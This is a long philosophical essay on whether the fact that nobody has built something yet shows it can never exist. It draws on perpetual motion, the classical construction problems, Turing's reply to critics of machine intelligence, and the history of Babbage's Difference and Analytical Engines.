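# Does the Absence of a Thing Now Show That It Can Never Exist? Inductive Reasoning about Technological Possibility

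## What it can mean to say that something cannot exist

There is no elevator to space, so there can be no elevator to space. Anyone who reasons this way is making an argument from absence, that is, an inference from "this does not exist yet" to "this can never exist". People have made the same inference about flying machines, about cures for diseases and about artificial intelligence, and critics usually answer that it has failed before. Much of the quarrel comes from the words "can never exist". The sentence about the elevator (a cable that would run from the ground out past geostationary orbit, for vehicles to climb) runs together four claims that need different evidence:

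- Nobody has built one.
- Nobody could build one with the knowledge, materials and money of today. It is *impossible at a time*, the time being now.
- Nobody will ever build one.
- A law of nature or a theorem excludes it, whatever anyone may come to know. It is *impossible in principle*.

If a law of nature makes a thing impossible in principle, the other three claims are also true: nobody has built it, nobody can build it now and nobody ever will. None of those three claims implies that the thing is impossible in principle. No bronze colossus stands at Rhodes today, but one stood there in the third century BC, so its absence now cannot show that such a statue is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives an example of something we cannot do with present means: nobody can get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has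 yet built planes that fast. No law of nature prevents such a trip, and a spacecraft in low orbit covers the same distance in about twelve minutes.

A thing can be possible and still never exist, because nobody wants it enough or because the money goes elsewhere. If no emerald has ever decorated a royal crown and none ever will, to use another of the encyclopedia's examples, then "no emerald ever decorates a royal crown" is true of all time, but a few rulers with different tastes would have made it false. "Nothing travels faster than light", by contrast, would still have been true if the universe had held more objects or if some of them had moved in other directions.

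"Cannot" has several senses, and three matter for technology. Something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, which is the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics. The encyclopedia's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives the example of a train travelling at 150 miles an hour. Something is technically possible at a given date if it is consistent with the laws of physics together with what people know, own and can afford at that date.

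The argument from absence can go wrong because a machine can be impossible in two senses. It is impossible in a given year if the laws of nature, together with the knowledge, materials and money available that year, rule it out. It is impossible in principle if the laws of nature alone rule it out. Unlike those laws, the available knowledge, materials and money change every year. A machine that is impossible in a given year may still be consistent with the laws of nature, and a survey of existing machines cannot settle whether it is, since each of them was made with the knowledge, materials and money of its time.

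For a long time, people had only failed attempts to go on, even when the thing they sought really was impossible. Barrow recounts in *Gödel and Physics* that engineers kept searching for perpetual motion machines until physicists worked out the consequences of the laws of thermodynamics in the nineteenth century. Mathematicians, too, had long thought various things impossible without being able to prove it. Then Abel proved that no formula made of ordinary arithmetic and roots solves the general equation of the fifth degree, and an 1837 proof showed that nobody can trisect a 60-degree angle with a straightedge and compasses. Someone with a marked ruler can trisect that angle, so the 1837 result is a design-specific limit, meaning a proof or finding that one kind of design cannot do a task, which leaves other designs open.

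### Three classes of the impossible

Whenever a field stalls, physicists face the question of whether they have reached a fundamental limit. In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, Hossenfelder (2010) asks whether they can ever tell, and she sorts impossibilities into three classes.

The laws of nature forbid some things, such as a particle with mass that travels faster than light. Other things are possible in theory but not in practice. Her example is detecting a single graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. According to a calculation she cites, a detector the size of Jupiter would not register one in the lifetime of the universe, and any improvement to the detector would make it collapse into a black hole. The remaining things are possible both in theory and in practice, but not yet. Scientists build on earlier results, so a whole field can stall until someone supplies a single missing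 theory or measurement.

Hossenfelder does not count "not yet" as a fundamental limit, because people can overcome it. She treats slow human thinking the same way, at least where more time would overcome it, so a discovery that everyone should have made thirty years ago was still, in her sense, not yet possible.

Her middle class includes things blocked by two different kinds of obstacle. The graviton detector fails because of physics, so it is very close to impossible in principle. She also mentions that a particle collider the size of the Milky Way could probe the regime where quantum gravity matters. Its obstacles are size and cost, which makes it a better example than the emerald of something possible that nobody will ever build.

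Hossenfelder distinguishes these classes from the reasons people have for suspecting that something is impossible. A physicist may have a theorem, an argument about practical limits, or only the observation that long efforts have led nowhere. That last observation is a claim of no present progress, which by itself does not show whether the thing is possible. Some physicists have nonetheless concluded, after decades without an agreed account of measurement in quantum mechanics, that there is nothing more to understand.

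She objects that as long as people keep trying, a lack of progress means only that progress has not been possible so far. She goes too far in equating a stalled search with "not yet", because a search for something that the laws of nature forbid would also stall. She is still right on the weaker point that the people searching cannot tell the two cases apart. Her standard is also certainty. She denies that even a theorem can establish a fundamental limit, since nobody can verify that its assumptions hold in the real world, and she points out that a loophole in one such theorem (the Coleman–Mandula theorem) led to the large literature on supersymmetry. By that standard, nobody knows that perpetual motion is impossible either. Her argument therefore shows that a lack of progress is not proof of impossibility. Whether it is evidence of impossibility is a different question, which requires distinguishing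 between two kinds of argument.

### Deduction and induction

In a deductive argument, the premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion, as in "All men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal." In an inductive argument, they are only supposed to make it likely, as in "Most Greeks eat olives and Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates eats olives." Both examples come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*. A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if its premises are also true. The corresponding terms for an inductive argument are strong and cogent. The entry also argues that nobody has distinguished the two kinds satisfactorily and that philosophers might do better without the distinction, though they would still have to ask how well an argument's premises support its conclusion.

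The argument from absence is invalid as a deduction, as the statue at Rhodes shows. But every weather forecast and medical diagnosis would fail the same test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* (2006) stresses that good inductions sometimes lead from true premises to false conclusions, as when a competent doctor misdiagnoses a rare disease. If inductions had to guarantee their conclusions, all of them would fail equally, and nobody could use that test to tell the competent doctor from a man tossing a coin. People therefore judge an inductive argument by its reliability, which is how often reasoning of this kind, from premises of this kind, arrives at the truth. A single right or wrong conclusion does not settle whether a method is reliable. Unlike a valid deduction, a good induction can also become a bad one when a new fact undercuts it, even if all its old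 premises are still true.

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that every induction assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. As Henderson explains in *The Problem of Induction*, Hume held that no one can demonstrate this assumption, because denying it involves no contradiction, and that no one can support it from past success without assuming it again. Externalists about justification answer that a person can reason well with a reliable rule even if she cannot show that it is reliable. Whether or not they are right, Hume's difficulty applies as much to the expectation that the next loaf of bread will nourish as to the expectation that nobody will build a space elevator, so it gives no reason to distrust the argument from absence in particular.

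The form of an induction does not show whether it is reliable. John Stuart Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion while thousands are not enough in other cases. If one passenger on a bus is moving north, we can infer that the others are too, but we can't infer from one passenger's being born on a prime-numbered day of the month that the others were as well. Henderson gives an example closer to technology. A person who has been under forty on every birthday so far can't infer from this that they will be under forty on the next one. They have never yet turned forty, but they will on a date that anyone can work out in advance.

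"Nobody has built it in any year so far" describes a run of the same form. To know whether the run will continue, we have to know what has kept the thing from existing and whether that obstacle will last. Even an excellent induction of this sort supports only the conclusion that nobody will ever build the thing. Concluding that it is impossible in principle requires a further premise about why nobody will, as the case of the emerald shows.

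### The argument from ignorance in both directions

Lander University's *The Appeal to Ignorance* defines the fallacy of that name as concluding that a statement is true simply because nobody has proved it false, or false simply because nobody has proved it true. Sceptics of a technology commit it when they conclude that a machine is impossible because nobody has shown that it is possible. Enthusiasts are just as prone to the opposite error of concluding that a machine is possible because nobody has shown otherwise.

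*Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) shows the fault in the argument from ignorance by running a medieval proof in both directions. In one direction, God exists because nobody has ever proven that God does not exist. In the other, God does not exist because nobody has ever proven that God exists. The two arguments are equally persuasive, but they contradict each other. John Locke, who named the argument in 1690, meant something milder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, he was describing a debater's demand that an opponent either accept a proof or produce a better one. Even then, the opponent's failure to produce a better proof is no reason to accept the one offered.

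The opposite mistake is harder to spot because "so it is possible" sounds modest. Adler (1997) breaks it into steps in *Arguing from Ignorance*. The arguer starts from the fact that nobody has disproved a claim and infers that the claim is possible, then that there is reason not to reject it, then that people should keep an open mind and investigate it, and finally that it is reasonable to believe it.

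Adler finds that the word "possible" changes its meaning during the argument. At first it means only that someone could tell a consistent story in which the claim is true and fits all the evidence. Such a story can nearly always be told, given enough freedom to invent extra assumptions. Adler quotes a defender of alien abduction reports who allowed that the visitors' craft defy the laws of physics but suggested that there may be further laws nobody has discovered. Later, "possible" means that the claim is a hypothesis worth serious attention, although nothing has been offered to justify the stronger meaning. A juror in the film *Twelve Angry Men* makes the same complaint when he protests that you can suppose anything, even that the building will fall on his head.

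Adler thinks the last step fails too, because keeping an open mind about a claim is different from believing it. Nobody has shown whether the number of stars is even or odd, so the right response is to suspend judgment. We can also suspend judgment when the only argument that a machine is possible, or impossible, is that nobody has shown otherwise.

Lander University's *Argumentum ad Ignorantiam* notes that some arguments from a lack of evidence are not fallacious, for instance where some evidence really does support one side. Adler goes further and treats reasoning from absent evidence as a separate and respectable kind of argument: if a claim were true, certain effects should have appeared by now, and they have not. A person who argues that something is impossible because nobody has done it commits the fallacy unless she can also give grounds for thinking that somebody would have done it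 by now if it were possible.

People hold four views about how often such grounds exist. The most confident is that a long absence, especially after serious effort, is good reason to conclude that a thing can never exist. Critics of that view reply with a parallel-case argument, which applies the same reasoning to a past case where its conclusion proved false. They usually choose the computer, as it would have looked two centuries ago, and hold that such errors discredit the inference. A third, stricter view is that only a law of nature or a theorem rules a thing out. The physicist David Deutsch expresses this view by saying that everything is achievable, given the right knowledge, unless a law of nature forbids it. The fourth view is that absence is evidence like any other, sometimes strong and sometimes almost worthless, and that one can calculate its strength.

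## The case for inferring "never" from "not yet"

People who hold the most confident of these views can limit their argument to things that many able people have badly wanted and long tried to make, by different methods and with enough money. If such a thing were possible, somebody would probably have made it by now, or at least come closer. Nobody has, so it is probably impossible and further attempts will probably fail too. This argument does not apply to things nobody has tried to make. Nobody had built a space elevator by 1900, but nobody had tried to, so its absence was not evidence that it was impossible.

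Defenders of this view can add that induction is the only way to find out what nature forbids. A law of nature is a generalisation from a limited number of observations, so a critic who accepts "a law forbids it" but never "everyone who tried has failed" also relies on induction. Perpetual motion is the best example, because the failures came before the law.

### Perpetual motion

A perpetual motion machine would keep running and do useful work without fuel or any other source of energy. People have looked for one since antiquity and nobody has built one, according to Invention & Technology's *The Perpetual Search For Perpetual Motion*. They had good reason to look, since work costs money and such a machine would do it for free. Bowler and Morus (2020) describe how the Industrial Revolution drew attention to the forces of nature as a way to power machinery, and how some of the resulting speculation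 concerned perpetual motion.

Some of the believers were respected scholars. In the early eighteenth century, Leibniz, Johann Bernoulli and the Leiden professor Willem 's Gravesande defended Johann Bessler, a longtime confidence man who claimed to have built a self-moving wheel. A later American inventor deceived Congress, but *Invention & Technology* recounts that *Scientific American* thought he had deceived himself too.

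The attempts were less varied than one might expect from their number. The article *Perpetual Motion* traces most of the plausible-looking machines to one idea, which appears in a drawing in Paris and again in a design from Bologna in 1678. Weights hang on a wheel so that each one is further from the axle on the way down than on the way up. A weight further from the axle turns the wheel more strongly, so the descending side seems certain to keep the wheel turning. But at any moment more weights are on the ascending side, and the extra weights cancel the advantage.

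The Skeptic's *Perpetuum mobile* gives a more general way to check such designs. Nearly all of them are cyclic, meaning the machine keeps returning to its starting position, so they can be checked by their energy balance over a whole cycle. When a weight of mass m sinks through a height h, gravity supplies energy mgh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Raising the weight again takes the same mgh, so gravity contributes no net energy over a full turn. Friction removes a little energy on each turn, so the wheel stops. The calculation doesn't depend on the hinges, the number of weights or the shape of the wheel, so it also covers wheels that nobody has drawn yet.

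Eighteenth-century mathematicians showed that perpetual motion was impossible for machines that use only mechanical forces such as gravity and springs, but not for machines that use heat, electricity or chemical reactions. One American proposed to split water with an electric current, burn the hydrogen to run a steam engine and use the engine to generate the current, so that the machine would make its own fuel. Each step worked separately, and calculations about mechanical forces could not show that the whole would fail. Physicists ruled out such schemes only after the 1840s, when James Joule and others measured how much heat a given amount of work produces and found that the ratio was always the same.

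Some people had treated the impossibility of perpetual motion as settled long before that. Around 1600 the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin used it as a premise to prove that any portion of a body of still water stays where it is. If one portion sank, the water that replaced it would sink for the same reason, and so on, so the water would circulate for ever, which Stevin thought absurd. The entry *Perpetual Movement* in the first edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* (1768–71) cited the failure of every attempt and the principles of mechanics as grounds for doubting that such a movement was possible.

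By the late nineteenth century, physicists had turned the doubt into a law, the conservation of energy. In *The principle of the conservation of energy*, an English translation of his 1887 prize essay, Planck (2024) tried to base the law as far as possible on observed facts, leaving out even the hypothesis that matter consists of molecules. He reasoned that if the argument included an unproved hypothesis, a conflict with experience might come from the hypothesis rather than the law. Once the law is secure, physicists can use it to test other hypotheses.

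Einstein described the whole of thermodynamics in similar terms. Rosinger's *Theories of Physics and Impossibilities* quotes a 1919 newspaper article in which Einstein wrote that thermodynamics starts from the "universally experienced fact that perpetuum motion is impossible". The Information Philosopher reproduces another translation, in which thermodynamics starts from the fact that perpetual motion "never occurs in ordinary experience". The second wording is more careful, because people experience only repeated failures and infer the impossibility from them, which is an argument from absence.

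The successful predictions that followed from the inference are probably better evidence for it than the failed machines are. In *The Theory of Relativity & Other Essays*, Einstein pointed out that a negative statement can strongly restrict which laws of nature are conceivable, and he gave "There exists no perpetuum mobile" as the one on which thermodynamics rests. If it is true, any proposed law that would let someone build such a machine is false. Physicists and engineers have derived many predictions from this, including how efficient an engine can be, and have found them correct. In a letter of about August 1917, Einstein wrote that such a theory needs no detailed model, and that this gives it both its certainty and its limitation. A patent examiner who relies on the principle can therefore reject a new design without finding the faulty part, but may be unable to tell the inventor what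 is wrong with it.

### The Paris Academy's decision of 1775

On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop receiving and examining papers on squaring the circle, that is, constructing a square of the same area as a given circle with only a straightedge and compasses. Jacob (2005) reports in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* that the ban also covered trisecting the angle and perpetual motion. A paper by a valet of the Duke of Orléans prompted the vote. He had arrived at π = 256/81 using his own definition of a square root as an eighth of the number. The Academy had received more than three hundred papers on the subject since 1686.

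The Academy did infer something from this long record, though it was mainly that arguing with circle-squarers was useless. Jacob lists four reasons that it gave:

- James Gregory and Newton had shown that the problem has no general solution for a sector of arbitrary size, which suggested that it has none for the whole circle.
- More than seventy years of experience had shown that correcting false solutions did not discourage their authors.
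- The public wrongly believed that governments had promised large rewards for a solution.
- The obsession had ruined several families.

Only the first reason bears on whether anyone can square the circle. A remark in the Academy's memoirs for 1701 comes much closer to an argument from absence. Its author wrote that if geometers dared to decide without absolute proof and were content with the strongest likelihood, they would long ago have agreed that squaring the circle is impossible. So the academicians already believed the conclusion, but their evidence did not meet the standard they expected of mathematics.

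They had little more evidence in 1775. Johann Heinrich Lambert had proved in 1768 that π is irrational (not a ratio of whole numbers), but few people noticed. His proof would not have settled the question, since the square root of 2 is also irrational and anyone can construct it as the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1.

In 1837, Pierre Wantzel published a proof that some angles cannot be trisected with a straightedge and compasses. Each step with these tools finds a point where lines or circles cross, and calculating its position takes nothing harder than a square root. Wantzel showed that the simplest polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients for any constructible length must therefore have degree 1, 2, 4, 8 or some other power of two. Trisecting a 60-degree angle requires a length equal to the cosine of 20 degrees, but the simplest equation for that length, 8x³ − 6x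 − 1 = 0, has degree three, so nobody can trisect the angle with these tools.

Squaring a circle of radius 1 requires a length equal to the square root of π. Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that π does not satisfy any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Its square root therefore does not satisfy one either, and the construction is impossible.

The Academy was right about all three problems, 62 years before the proof for the angle and 107 years before the proof for the circle. This supports inferring "never" from repeated failure, although three cases can't show how often such verdicts are right. Lindemann's theorem, like Wantzel's, is a design-specific limit, and anyone who needs the area of a circle for a practical purpose can calculate it as accurately as they like.

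### Turing on machines that "never" do something

The mathematician Alan Turing thought that the same kind of inference had misled people about computers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replied to critics who granted that machines could do many things but insisted that no machine would ever do some further thing. His examples include being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

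The critics usually gave no reasons, so Turing suggested one for them. A man sees thousands of machines in his lifetime. They are ugly, each serves a very limited purpose and is useless for even a slightly different one, and none varies its behaviour much. He concludes that machines in general have to be like this. Turing called this scientific induction and thought it was largely unconscious, as when a burnt child avoids the fire.

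Turing first replied that many of these limits were associated with the small storage capacity of the machines people had seen. Until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits was very rare. The computer at Manchester could store about 165,000 binary digits, and Turing expected machines with a capacity of about a billion within fifty years or so. A digital computer with enough storage and speed also breaks the rule that a machine serves only one purpose, since a new program can give it a different purpose. Turing recalled that a few years earlier, people who heard what such computers could do, but not how they worked, often refused to believe it.

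He did not think induction explained the whole list. He wrote that critics who hear how a machine might do one of these things are often unimpressed, because the method is mechanical and so seems "rather base". Such critics are really objecting that the machine would not be conscious, and seeing more or better machines would not change their minds. The claim that machines cannot make mistakes is wrong because a machine that draws conclusions by induction will sometimes draw false ones, as people do.

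His second reply was that "the works and customs of mankind" are poor material for induction, because reliable results require investigating "a very large part of space-time". He observed that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

Taken literally, Turing's objection would also undermine the induction that perpetual motion machines are impossible. Those machines were human works too, and inventors tried to build them on only one planet over a few centuries, so the sample is also small. Turing could answer that the case against perpetual motion never rested on failed machines alone. Physicists have also measured energy in animals, chemical reactions and the light of distant stars, and these measurements cover a large part of space and time.

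The example of the children suggests a better version of the objection, which is that a sample has to vary in whatever respect might make a difference. A child in Kent may have heard thousands of people speak, but they all live in one country, and where people live largely determines what they speak. A week in Calais would teach the child more than another ten years at home. Likewise, someone in 1950 who examined another thousand looms and typewriters would have learned nothing about a machine with a large store. A sample's share of space-time matters only because a larger share usually brings more variety.

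### Which patterns continue

Mill's example of the passengers on the bus shows that some patterns extend to new cases and others do not. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that we cannot tell which patterns extend from the observed cases alone. He invented the word "grue" to show this. Given some future date, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does. All the emeralds examined so far are green, so they are also grue. Both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence, but they imply different colors for every emerald first examined after the date.

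Goodman called extending a pattern to new cases "projection." He thought people should prefer to project words that have often been projected before, such as "green" rather than "grue."

Turing's critics faced a less artificial version of this problem. The machines they had seen fitted both the generalisation that all machines are inflexible and the generalisation that machines are inflexible if and only if their stores are small. No number of machines with small stores could show which was right. Goodman's rule would not have helped much, and may even have favoured the wrong answer, because people had been making predictions about machines for centuries but hardly any about storage capacity. To choose well, the critics needed some idea of why the machines were inflexible.

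### Predicting what people will know

Predicting that a technology will never exist often also means predicting what people will know. Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict future knowledge scientifically. If a physicist could work out today what her successors will discover in thirty years, she would already know it, so they would not be the ones to discover it. Since the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, nobody can predict that either.

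This counts against anyone who says that a thing will never exist merely because nobody can see how to make it, and equally against the enthusiast who says that somebody will surely make it one day. Both take for granted an answer to whether anyone will find out how to make it.

Popper's argument shows that people cannot know the content of a future discovery, so it is weaker against rough odds than against detailed forecasts. An editor can be confident that next year's physics journals will contain something new without knowing what it is, and an investor can think one discovery more likely than another. The argument also doesn't apply to a "never" that rests on a law of nature. Popper held that such laws can be stated as claims about what nobody can build, and gave the example that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. That claim is true whatever else people learn, unless energy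 is not conserved.

### Why the inference worked for one machine and not the other

In 1950 almost nobody had tried to build a machine with a sense of humour, and engineers mostly used the few electronic computers that existed for arithmetic. The absence of such a machine was therefore like that of a space elevator in 1900. By contrast, inventors had wanted perpetual motion machines and had tried for centuries to build them. Rosinger remarks that physicists adopted the inconvenient alternative when they denied that any such machine exists. Turing suspected that many of his opponents wanted their conclusion to be true, because people like to believe that they are superior to the rest of creation. This wish does not show that they were wrong, but it may explain why so many of them accepted so little evidence.

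Repeated failures are weak evidence that something is impossible if every attempt uses the same method. The strength of the evidence depends on search coverage, the probability that the efforts so far would have produced the thing if it were possible, which can be roughly estimated. A hundredth perpetual motion wheel with shifting weights adds almost nothing to this coverage. Barrow notes that chemistry had its own long debate about whether anyone could make gold from base metals. Alchemists tried for many centuries, but heating, dissolving and mixing metals all leave the nuclei of the atoms unchanged, and the nucleus is what makes an atom gold. Twentieth-century physicists made tiny amounts of gold by bombarding other metals, including mercury, with fast particles. The alchemists' failures were good evidence that furnaces and acids could not make gold, but poor evidence that no other method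 could.

A common cause of past failures justifies "never" only if nobody can remove that cause. The machines of Turing's day had too little memory, and furnaces could not turn one element into another, but engineers could build larger memories and physicists could find ways to change a nucleus. Perpetual motion machines failed because of the conservation of energy, which nobody has found a way round. That limit applies to the task itself, getting more work out than goes in, so it makes no difference whether the machine uses weights, magnets or steam. Turing's critics had described the machines they knew. To rule out a machine with a sense of humour in the same way, they would have had to say what a sense of humour requires and why no machine of any design could supply it.

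## The computer as a counterexample

Critics of the inference from "not yet" to "never" usually answer it with the computer. Their parallel-case argument has four steps:

1. In 1825 nobody had built a general-purpose computer, and nobody could point to any progress towards one.
2. If those two facts were enough to show that a thing can never exist, they would have shown in 1825 that a computer can never exist.
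3. Computers exist.
4. So those two facts are not enough to show that a thing can never exist.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody disputes that computers exist. Someone who thinks the inference works today but failed in 1825 has to identify a difference between then and now. Their argument that a thing can never exist then depends on that difference as well as on the thing's absence today.

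The first premise is true, but only because nobody in 1825 knew what would count as progress. The English mathematician Charles Babbage was already building a calculating machine. It was meant for one kind of job, and he did not think of a general-purpose machine until about 1834, after work on the first had stopped. In hindsight, his earlier work was a step towards the computer, but he could not have known that in 1825. A claim that there is no present progress can be wrong in this way whenever people don't yet know which work will matter.

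The sentence "modern computers could not exist two centuries ago" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a computer was impossible in 1825, which is true of an electronic one, since nobody had a transistor or even a vacuum tube. It can also mean that nobody could ever build one, which is false. The parallel-case argument depends only on the second claim being false. The first is still worth checking, because if people could have built a machine at the time but didn't, its absence did not show that it was impossible even then.

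### Babbage's Difference Engine

Babbage wanted accurate mathematical tables because the printed ones that navigators, bankers and engineers relied on were full of mistakes. His Difference Engine was to calculate tables by the method of finite differences, which needs only addition. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, have gaps of 3, 5 and 7 between them, and each gap is 2 larger than the last. A machine that holds the numbers 16, 7 and 2 can therefore find the next square by adding 2 to 7 to get 9, then adding 9 to 16 to get 25. Each toothed wheel stood for one decimal digit, and the engine was to print its own results so that typesetters could not introduce errors.

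Babbage knew that his history of dropped plans suggested he would fail again. In December 1821 he wrote to the astronomer John Herschel, who had watched him drop them, that he had reasons to reject "the strong probability of failure derived from experience". By June 1822 he had a small working model.

The British government paid for a full-size engine, and the toolmaker Joseph Clement made the parts. The design required about 25,000. In 1832 Clement assembled a section from about 2,000 of them, and it still works. In 1833 he and Babbage fell out over payment for moving the workshop, and Clement stopped work with about 12,000 parts finished. The work cost £17,470, at a time when a steam locomotive cost £784. The government gave up the project in 1842. Babbage's son Henry claimed in *The Analytical Engine* that another £500 or so would have finished the calculating part, though he was not an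 impartial source.

Swade argues in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* that no evidence from the time supports a claim often made in histories of computing, that Babbage failed because Victorian engineers could not make parts precisely enough. In a later talk at Stanford, *Babbage Difference Engine #2* (1999), Swade gave other reasons for the failure. The government had set no budget or delivery date, experts disagreed about whether the engine would be useful, and Babbage kept insulting the people whose support he needed.

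Swade was a curator at the Science Museum in London, and from 1985 he led a project there to settle the question by building one of Babbage's engines. The museum chose Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage designed between 1847 and 1849. It calculates to 31 figures but has a third as many parts as the first engine. The museum's experts measured surviving parts of the first engine and found that Clement could make copies of a part that matched to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch. Contractors then made the new parts with modern machines, but no more precisely than Clement could have.

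The engineers finished assembling the calculating section in May 1991. It jammed repeatedly for months before completing its first full calculation without an error on 29 November. The Science Museum Group's *Difference Engine No.2* dates the printer's addition to 2002. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*, Babbage's engine would have worked if he had built it, and precision was not what stopped him.

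The museum's engineers had to correct the design. Babbage had drawn the mechanism for carrying tens with some wheels turning the wrong way, so it could not have worked, and he had left out any means of locking the wheels once an operator had set them. The team fixed both faults with devices Babbage could have used. Babbage would presumably have found the same faults during assembly, and he was at least as able to correct them. The cost is harder to judge. Even parts from computer-controlled machines needed adjusting by hand, and Victorian workmen would have had to make and fit all 4,000 parts of the calculating section without such machines. But Babbage inherited £100,000 in 1827, and Swade thinks he could have paid for an engine himself.

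Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard, who had read about Babbage's work, completed a smaller difference engine in Sweden in 1843. It had a wooden frame, and they made it with hand tools and a primitive lathe. It worked, so we do not need a reconstruction to show that a difference engine could be built at the time.

### The Analytical Engine

The Analytical Engine matters more for the parallel-case argument than a difference engine, which can perform only one fixed task and so is not a computer in the modern sense. An 1843 statement in the *Philosophical Magazine* dates the Analytical Engine's invention to about a year after work on the Difference Engine stopped, and describes its power over complicated arithmetic as "nearly unbounded".

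The design had a "store" to hold numbers and a "mill" to do arithmetic with them, much like the memory and processor of a modern computer. Punched cards controlled the mill. To work out (ab + c)d, the operator would supply four cards with the numbers a, b, c and d. One operation card would make the mill multiply a by b, a second would make it add c to the product, and a third would make it multiply the sum by d. With other cards, the same machine could do a different calculation. The engine could also follow different steps depending on an earlier result.

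Turing called the Analytical Engine a universal digital computer. Such a machine can imitate any machine that moves in jumps from one definite state to another, given a suitable program and enough storage and speed. In theory, then, all universal computers with enough storage and speed can do the same things, whether they use electricity or brass wheels. Turing estimated that the Engine would have been faster than a human calculator but about a hundred times slower than the computer at Manchester, which was itself slow by the standards of 1950.

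Babbage planned a machine with about as much storage as the Manchester computer. His published plans mention a store of 1,000 columns with 50 wheels each. Each wheel had ten positions, so the store could have been in any of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, which is about the number Turing gave for the Manchester computer. Late in life Babbage considered a smaller engine with 200 columns of 25 wheels, which would have held a tenth as many digits.

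Babbage never built an Analytical Engine. He kept revising the designs until he died in 1871 and left only a small piece of the mill. Seven years later the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee, which included the mathematicians Arthur Cayley and William Clifford, whether to pay for one. Ptak (2019) reprints the committee's conclusions. Its members had no doubt that a working engine would be useful, but they thought the design "not more than a theoretical possibility", meaning that they were not certain anyone could put it together so that it ran smoothly and did its work. They thought that some further invention might be necessary and that the engine would cost at least tens of thousands of pounds. With some reluctance, they advised against funding it and suggested that a simpler machine for multiplying might be worth building.

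More than forty years after Babbage's idea, there was still no engine. The committee had reasonable doubts about these particular drawings, since most were not detailed enough for a workshop to use, but it did not conclude that there could never be an engine. Nobody can say with confidence whether Victorian engineers could have built the Analytical Engine. The Science Museum's success is encouraging but does not settle the matter, because the museum built a different and much simpler machine.

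Henry Babbage was more hopeful than the committee. In *The Analytical Engine*, a paper he read to the British Association in 1888, he said he was "well assured that a time will come" when someone would complete such an engine. Within about sixty years engineers had built general-purpose computers, though from electronic parts that he could not have foreseen.

### What people said at the time

The four-step argument requires only that someone in the 1820s could have inferred from the absence of computers that they were impossible, not that anyone did. But critics often object that "people said the same about computers", which is a historical claim, and most of the recorded judgements on Babbage's engines were about something other than whether they were possible.

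George Biddell Airy, the Astronomer Royal, is the best-known opponent. *Autobiography of Sir George Biddell Airy* records that in September 1842 the Chancellor of the Exchequer asked him whether Babbage's machine was useful and whether the government should spend more on it. Airy replied that it was worthless. The Computer History Museum's *George Biddell Airy* describes his objections as reasoned but narrow, since he considered only the making of practical tables, mainly at his own observatory. He may have been wrong about the engine's value, but calling it worthless did not imply that it was impossible to build. Twenty years earlier, the chemist William Wollaston had made a similar complaint after trying the small model, which he thought very pretty but could not see how anyone would make productive.

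Ada Lovelace, who translated and annotated an account of the Analytical Engine in the 1840s, wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Later readers have often taken this to apply to all machines. The physicist Douglas Hartree pointed out in 1949 that it does not rule out building electronic equipment that thinks for itself. He called whether this was possible in principle an exciting question, and said only that the machines of Lovelace's day did not seem to have the property.

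Turing agreed, and pointed out that Lovelace's evidence could not have settled the question even for the Analytical Engine. The engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed and the right program, it could have imitated any digital computer. If some digital computer can originate something, then the engine may, in a sense, have had that ability all along. Turing did not blame Lovelace or Babbage for missing this, since they had no obligation to claim everything they could have claimed.

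The closest thing to an argument from absence appears in *The Calculating Engine*, an article about the Difference Engine that the science writer Dionysius Lardner published in the *Edinburgh Review* in July 1834. He wrote that the general public could hardly conceive that such a machine was possible, while people who knew the mathematics saw at a glance that it was. He also mentioned that some people took the long delays as "presumptions against its practicability". Lardner replied that James Watt had spent about twenty years and £50,000 improving the steam engine, which others had already invented, so nobody should expect a newer and more complicated machine to arrive quickly.

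Lardner was right that the Difference Engine was practicable. But he also wrote that it was close to completion, and *Automatic Computation* points out that work on it had collapsed the year before. A prediction in 1834 that Babbage would never finish it would have been correct. Watt's example showed that success can follow a long delay, but it gave no reason to think that this delay would end in success.

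The people whose disbelief Turing recalled from the 1940s were at least talking about computers, but he did not name any of them, and they lived more than a century after the 1820s. These records therefore contain no one who looked around in 1825, saw no computers and concluded that there could never be any. The logic of the reply does not depend on such a person having existed, but critics who say that people really reasoned this way about computers need better evidence.

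### The hot-air balloon

Even the cheapest difference engine took skill and time to build. A hot-air balloon needs little more than cloth, rope and a fire, but nobody flew in one until the Montgolfier brothers built theirs in 1783. In *Cryonics and Technological Inevitability*, Mike Darwin, a writer on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), says he thinks the Romans could have done it. They made a lot of canvas for sails and awnings, and they had good reason to want a way over a city's walls. Joseph-Michel Montgolfier is supposed to have had the idea while watching embers rise from a fire, which any Roman could also have seen.

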